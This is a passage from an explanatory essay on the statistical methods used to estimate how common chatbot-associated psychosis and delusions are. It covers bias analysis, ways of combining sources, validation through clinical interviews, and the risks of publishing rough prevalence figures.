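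*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms. A company can see that someone chats until four in the morning but not that they have stopped visiting their sister. Researchers can ask about the visits in a survey, but the answers will give only a rough idea of the hours spent chatting. A definition that requires both late-night use and withdrawal would be good, but researchers could apply it only to people whose logs and survey answers they can link.

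### Bounds and bias analysis

Researchers can calculate how much an error might matter even when they can't measure it. The simplest way is to set bounds, which are the lowest and highest values that the data and a few stated limits allow. Suppose that between 20% and 90% of OpenAI's flags for psychosis and mania are correct, and that the classifier catches between 30% and 90% of the people who show signs. The true weekly share is then between 0.016% and 0.21%. Readers who think 20% is too high can use their own limit and recalculate the bounds.

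Bounds give the most extreme combination of errors the same weight as any other. Probabilistic bias analysis avoids this by giving each error a range, drawing a random value from each range and correcting the estimate with those values. A computer repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows the combined uncertainty.

In the blog survey, for example, the main uncertainties are how many close ties affected people have compared with others (0.5 to 1 times as many), the share of those ties who would notice and report the illness (0.2 to 0.9), and the share of reports that are correct (0.2 to 0.9). If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.2 to 0.4 is as likely as 0.4 to 0.8, the median corrected rate is about 1 in 5,700, and 95% of the results lie between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 19,000. The most extreme combinations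 give 1 in 900 and 1 in 36,000, well outside this range.

The result depends on the ranges, which here are guesses. If the share of correct reports could be as low as 0.05, the median would fall to about 1 in 11,000. A bias analysis should therefore list its ranges next to its result. The analysis also shows which measurements would help most. The range for affected people's number of ties changes the result by a factor of two at most, while each of the other two ranges changes it by a factor of 4.5, so a researcher with little money should spend it on measuring those two quantities.

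Some of the ranges could come from evidence. Brown and colleagues found that only 37% of the people with a psychotic disorder in the past year thought they had ever had psychosis or schizophrenia. That figure is a better starting point than a guess for estimating the sensitivity of a direct question about psychosis.

### Combining several estimates

Statisticians often combine several estimates of the same quantity by taking an average that gives more weight to the precise ones. The usual weight is one divided by the estimate's variance. Flynn and Gustafson use weights of this kind to combine several multiplier estimates of the size of one hidden population, and have applied their method to opioid overdoses in British Columbia.

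Averaging estimates weighted by their precision works badly when they measure different things. Suppose OpenAI had checked a million users. Its 0.07% would have a standard error of about 0.0027 percentage points, compared with 0.0014 for the blog's 0.012%. The weighted average would be 0.025%, with a margin of only 0.002 points either way. This average is precise, but it doesn't estimate any particular rate, because it mixes people who showed possible signs in a given week with people whose friends ever noticed AI psychosis.

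A Bayesian synthesis can handle the differences, though it takes more work. The researcher starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for the true rate. For each source, they then write down how a given true rate would produce the published figure. OpenAI's figure would be the sum of the background and chatbot-related illness that users reveal, plus false flags. The Vanderbilt figure would be the true rate among patients multiplied by the share of cases that reach the notes. The computer then finds the true rates that make all the published figures reasonably likely together. If the researcher is very unsure about background illness, OpenAI's figure will rightly have little effect on the answer.

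HIV programmes have the most experience with this problem because they need to know how many people inject drugs or sell sex. Flynn and Gustafson describe the multiplier method and Bayesian models as common tools for estimating the size of these groups.

Estimates from different methods don't always agree. In Curitiba, correcting for drug users' secrecy and smaller networks raised the scale-up estimate from 3.3% to 6.3%, even further from the 0.6% estimated from treatment records. The researchers published the figures together instead of averaging them, and looked for errors that could explain the gap. The most important remaining question was how many reports were false. Feehan and Salganik later worked out how false reports bias a scale-up estimate, and discussed two research designs that could measure how common such reports are.

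Brown and colleagues resolved a smaller disagreement in the English psychosis survey by finding out why two estimates differed, which was more useful than averaging them. Many people whose answers suggested psychosis never had the follow-up clinical examination. One method gave extra weight to similar people who did have it, and produced the 0.5% estimate. The other counted unexamined people as cases if they met at least two screening criteria, and produced 0.8%. Brown and colleagues found that people could meet some of the screening criteria because of a hospital stay decades ago or a drug taken for nausea, so they chose 0.5% as the main figure, while warning that it is probably conservative.

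### A procedure for checking

The English survey is also a good model for checking estimates of chatbot harm. In that survey, 678 participants (about 10%) met at least one screening criterion for psychosis. Clinically trained interviewers examined 276 of them and confirmed a psychotic disorder in the past year in 16. Without these interviews, the survey would have overstated the prevalence by a factor of about 25.

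A study of chatbot delusions would begin with a case definition that every source can apply. The definition suggested for network scale-up, a fixed false belief with consequences that a friend could see, would work if it also set a minimum duration, such as a week. The researchers would record separately whether the belief began before the chatbot use, so that readers could count symptoms shown, worsened and caused from the same data.

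Every survey in the study would include a placebo question and one for which the true rate is known. The placebo question could be whether people have used an invented chatbot. If 0.9% say they have, a result of 1.1% for delusions is mostly noise. The second question could be about recent stays in a psychiatric hospital. Planted conversations could test a company's classifier in the same way.

Clinicians would then interview everyone who answered "yes". In a survey of 50,000 adults with a true prevalence of 0.1%, 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 534 people would answer "yes", and 35 of them would be real cases. Clinicians could manage that many interviews, but many people would refuse. Only 41% of those eligible in England took part in the second stage, and at that rate clinicians would interview about 220 people and find 14 cases.

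They would also have to interview some people who said "no". Brown and colleagues assumed that everyone who screened negative was well, even if an examination for another condition found psychosis. This simplifies the estimate but leaves out people with no insight and no history of treatment, whom a survey of chatbot delusions most needs to find.

With respondents' consent, the researchers would link these answers to chat logs. They would then have a survey answer and a classifier result for each person, and a clinician's judgement for some. They could calculate how many confirmed cases the classifier missed and how many of the people it flagged were well. People who refuse to share their logs may differ from those who agree, but the researchers could compare the two groups' survey answers.

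Finally, the researchers should choose sources whose errors have different causes, because agreement supports an estimate only if the sources would probably disagree if the estimate were wrong. The Danish and Vanderbilt searches both depend on clinicians asking about chatbots, so their figures would agree just as well if both services recorded one case in ten as if both recorded every case.

Averaging more sources reduces their separate errors but not an error they all share. Suppose each source has its own random error of about 30%, and all of them share another error of about 30%. A single source will typically be wrong by about 42%, and the average of ten will still be wrong by about 31%.

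News coverage could bias several estimates in the same direction, since a widely read story may prompt psychiatrists, relatives and blog readers to report more cases at the same time. It doesn't change how a classifier labels chats, but a classifier misses whatever people don't type. Comparing telemetry with interviews of a random sample of patients would therefore be a much better check than comparing two searches of hospital notes, which could share the same errors.

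### Whether to publish rough numbers early

Alexander defended his estimate on the grounds that it gave an order of magnitude where none existed, and there is a good case for publishing such figures. A psychiatric service for 400,000 adults should expect four cases if the rate is 1 in 100,000, and 50 if it is 1 in 8,000. Either way, it makes sense to train staff and add a question about chatbots to the assessment form. If the UK survey's 4% were right, there would be 16,000 cases and the service would need to plan for an emergency. A rough estimate is enough to choose between these responses, and a service that waited several years for a better one would have to rely on anecdotes in the meantime.

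A tentative estimate can start to sound certain as people repeat it. OpenAI wrote of "possible signs" and called its analysis initial. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* repeated the warning that the numbers were rough, but reported that 0.07% of users "show signs of psychosis or mania". A later journal article, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, says the company's data "show" that over a million users have signs of severe mental distress.

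Careful writers also change findings when they repeat them. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, argues sensibly that health service records are probably the best source of representative data, and that governments should require companies to report safety problems. But he describes the Danish patients as 38 cases in which chatbot use "caused harm", although the researchers had not shown causation. He also says the notes came from 1.5 million people, which is roughly the population of the region. They came from about 54,000 patients, so dividing 38 by Reiter's figure would give a rate 28 times too low.

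The case for publishing the estimates is stronger than the case against, because newspapers will print some number anyway and it may as well come with a method that others can check. Researchers can make their figures harder to misuse by giving a range, since 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 19,000 is more honest than 1 in 8,000 and harder to turn into a headline. They can also put the population, the period and the word "possible" in the same sentence as the number, because readers who copy the sentence will often leave out the footnote.
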